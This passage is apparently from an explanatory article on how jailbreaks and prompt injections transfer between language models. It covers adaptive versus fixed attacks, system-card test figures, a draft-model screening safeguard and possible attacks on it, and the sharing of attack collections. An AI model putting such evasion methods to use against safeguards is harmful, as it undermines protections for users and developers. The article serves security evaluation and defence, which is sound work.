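The competition also could not show whether attacks transfer better because the source model is robust or because it is similar to the target. Attacks developed against Sonnet were the only ones from another model that worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Sonnet is one of the most robust models in the study, but it also comes from the same developer as Opus. A better comparison would use a robust and a weak source model from the target's developer, and one of each from another developer.

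### Misreading a pass

A model that resists a collection of transferred attacks may still be easy to attack directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing only fixed sets of old attacks or general-purpose searches. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that try to keep an agent focused on the user's request, adapted injections succeeded more than 95% of the time, while a benchmark's fixed injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

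The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed ways of disguising a harmful request hardly ever worked on these two newer closed models, which remained vulnerable mostly to attacks that adjusted to their answers.

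Like other fixed attacks, transferred attacks are limited because the attacker stops adjusting them before they reach the target. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. Two tests in the card illustrate this. One used 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they transferred well between models. The other used injections by professional red-teamers against agents browsing the web. Both sets of results in the table are for models that reason before answering, without external safeguards.

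| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred attacks: chance of success within 15 tries | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Browser attacks: scenarios with a success in 10 tries | 71 of 129 (55%) | 9 of 129 (7%) |

Mythos 5 looked safer in the first test and far less safe in the second. The tests cover different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the difference. But a developer that ran only the transferred attacks would have had little warning of how vulnerable Mythos 5 was in a browser. None of the browser attacks worked on either model with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on.

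### Misreading a failure

A high success rate can also be misleading if the attacks are old and widely known. Anyone can copy such attacks, so their success doesn't show that practising on an open-weight model helps an attacker. The developer should still fix the weakness. But to learn whether surrogates help attackers, it needs to compare the success rate of new attacks prepared on open-weight models with that of attacks that were already public.

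A model can also do badly because the collection includes attacks that people developed on it. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, about 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. The 2,679 included 44 attacks developed on Opus 4.5 itself, at least half of which worked again. Without those 44, the success rate would have been at most about 1.7%. Anthropic similarly cautions that its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable with those for other models, because Gemini was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

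Comparisons between companies are also uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models without external safeguards but could reach other developers' models only through their public services, which may have had some. On the transferred collection, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 tries was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If safeguards were protecting Sol, the difference between the models themselves could be even larger.

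### What a sound transfer test would report

A sound test would separate the effects of the source model, the attack and the safeguards. The table uses invented success rates to show how a developer might report one type of attack.

| Where the attacks came from | Model alone | With external safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Older published attacks | 2% | 0.2% |
| Weak open-weight model, different family | 2% | 0.2% |
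| Robust open-weight model, different family | 7% | 0.7% |
| Weak open-weight model, same family | 4% | 0.4% |
| Robust open-weight model, same family | 15% | 1.5% |
| Target itself | 30% | 6% |

In this example, a weak surrogate from another family gives the attacker nothing beyond what is already public. A surrogate helps more if it is robust or similar to the target, and most if it is both. Developing the attack directly on the target works better still, especially when external safeguards are on, because the attacker can adapt to them too.

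Which row matters most depends on what a real attacker can do. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and risk detection with each attempt. Someone who hides an injection on a web page may never learn how a stranger's agent responded. Transferred attacks test that situation realistically, while direct attacks show what a patient attacker with good access could achieve.

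The developer would need a separate table for each type of attack, because readable prompts, optimised suffixes and altered images transfer differently. It should also try each attack several times. In a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong injections, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded, so the developer also needs to report how the testers chose their attacks.

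When a program cannot check whether an attack succeeded, as with most jailbreaks, using several judges can reduce mistakes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* rechecked every apparent success with a panel of three language models and took the majority verdict.

A result of zero also needs a margin of error. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. In the browser test with the strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 1,290 tries, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.23%. But those tries covered only 129 scenarios, with ten tries each. If tries in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

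Anthropic's coding test has several of these features. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, practised on earlier models and then attacked Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 tries in each. With reasoning on, 0.56% of tries succeeded and 13 scenarios had at least one success. Safeguards that inspect material before the agent acts on it reduced these figures to 0.18% and four scenarios. Readers cannot tell whether the earlier models were open or closed, or how robust they were, because the results do not include their names.

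Developers differ in how much they report. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for the older GPT-5.2 had no figures comparable to those from an outside test in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over longer conversations. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the collection of transferred injections. This comparison is useful for tracking changes between versions, but it does not show how much an open-weight surrogate would help an attacker.

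### Screening prompts with small models

Defenders can use transfer to catch jailbreaks before they reach a large model. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) had a very small model write 20 draft answers to each prompt. The system blocked the prompt if a safety classifier judged more than 15% of the drafts unsafe. The drafts' quality did not matter because users never saw them.

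The system can block a jailbreak that works on the small model only some of the time. It blocks a prompt when at least four of the 20 drafts are unsafe. If each draft has an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, this happens about 89% of the time. If the chance is 2%, as it might be for a harmless prompt, it happens less than 0.1% of the time. At 10%, it happens only 13% of the time, so the system would usually fail to block a jailbreak that rarely affects the small model.

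Cai and colleagues tested the system with jailbreaks prepared on three now fairly old open-weight models. The better of two small models reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% on average, compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for optimised suffixes but only 7.7% for jailbreaks written in more natural language. Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for a large model's full answer and then checking it took more than five minutes in the slowest case. The system allowed 98% of ordinary harmless prompts, though the test did not focus on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are harder to classify.

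The small model may not need to share any flaw with the large one to help reveal what a disguised request is about. One small model, OPT-125M, has had no safety training, so it may respond harmfully to any harmful request it understands, with or without a jailbreak. But it could miss a request in a cipher that only the large model can read, and the gap between what the two can read may widen as large models improve.

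Cai and colleagues also considered an attacker who looks for prompts that jailbreak the large model but still get harmless drafts from the small one. They argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they did not try the attack. Many defences that seemed strong against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones, so their argument needs testing.

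### Sharing attacks between developers

When one attack works on many companies' models, fixing one model leaves the others exposed. Dziemian and colleagues identified a group of 63 nearly identical injections that between them had worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Software companies face a similar problem when many products share a faulty component. They can often install the same corrected version, but each AI developer may have to retrain its own models or change its own safeguards.

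Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full collection to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Developers other than Anthropic therefore did not automatically receive the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, although these attacks worked well on their models. The two institutes are well placed to pass on such findings, because they can compare results across companies without giving every company its competitors' data.

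Sharing attacks more widely makes leaks more likely, and leaking an attack that works against the most robust model is particularly dangerous. Developers can also train on a shared collection until their models resist those attacks, without becoming much better at resisting new ones. Testers therefore need to keep some attacks private and replace the collection regularly. Anthropic has already retired one older benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, and Gray Swan plans to update its competition every quarter.

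Transfer tests can also help researchers decide what to publish. Gray Swan released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model in the replay. This gives other researchers real examples to study while limiting the danger to users of closed models. Users of Qwen or similar open-weight models get less protection, and an attack that failed in one replay could still succeed in another.

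Government testers can find safeguard flaws that a collection of old attacks would miss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers worked directly on the company's systems and developed a universal jailbreak that evaded its detection methods. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one attack. Other companies' classifiers may have similar flaws, so testers could check them before anyone publishes the details.
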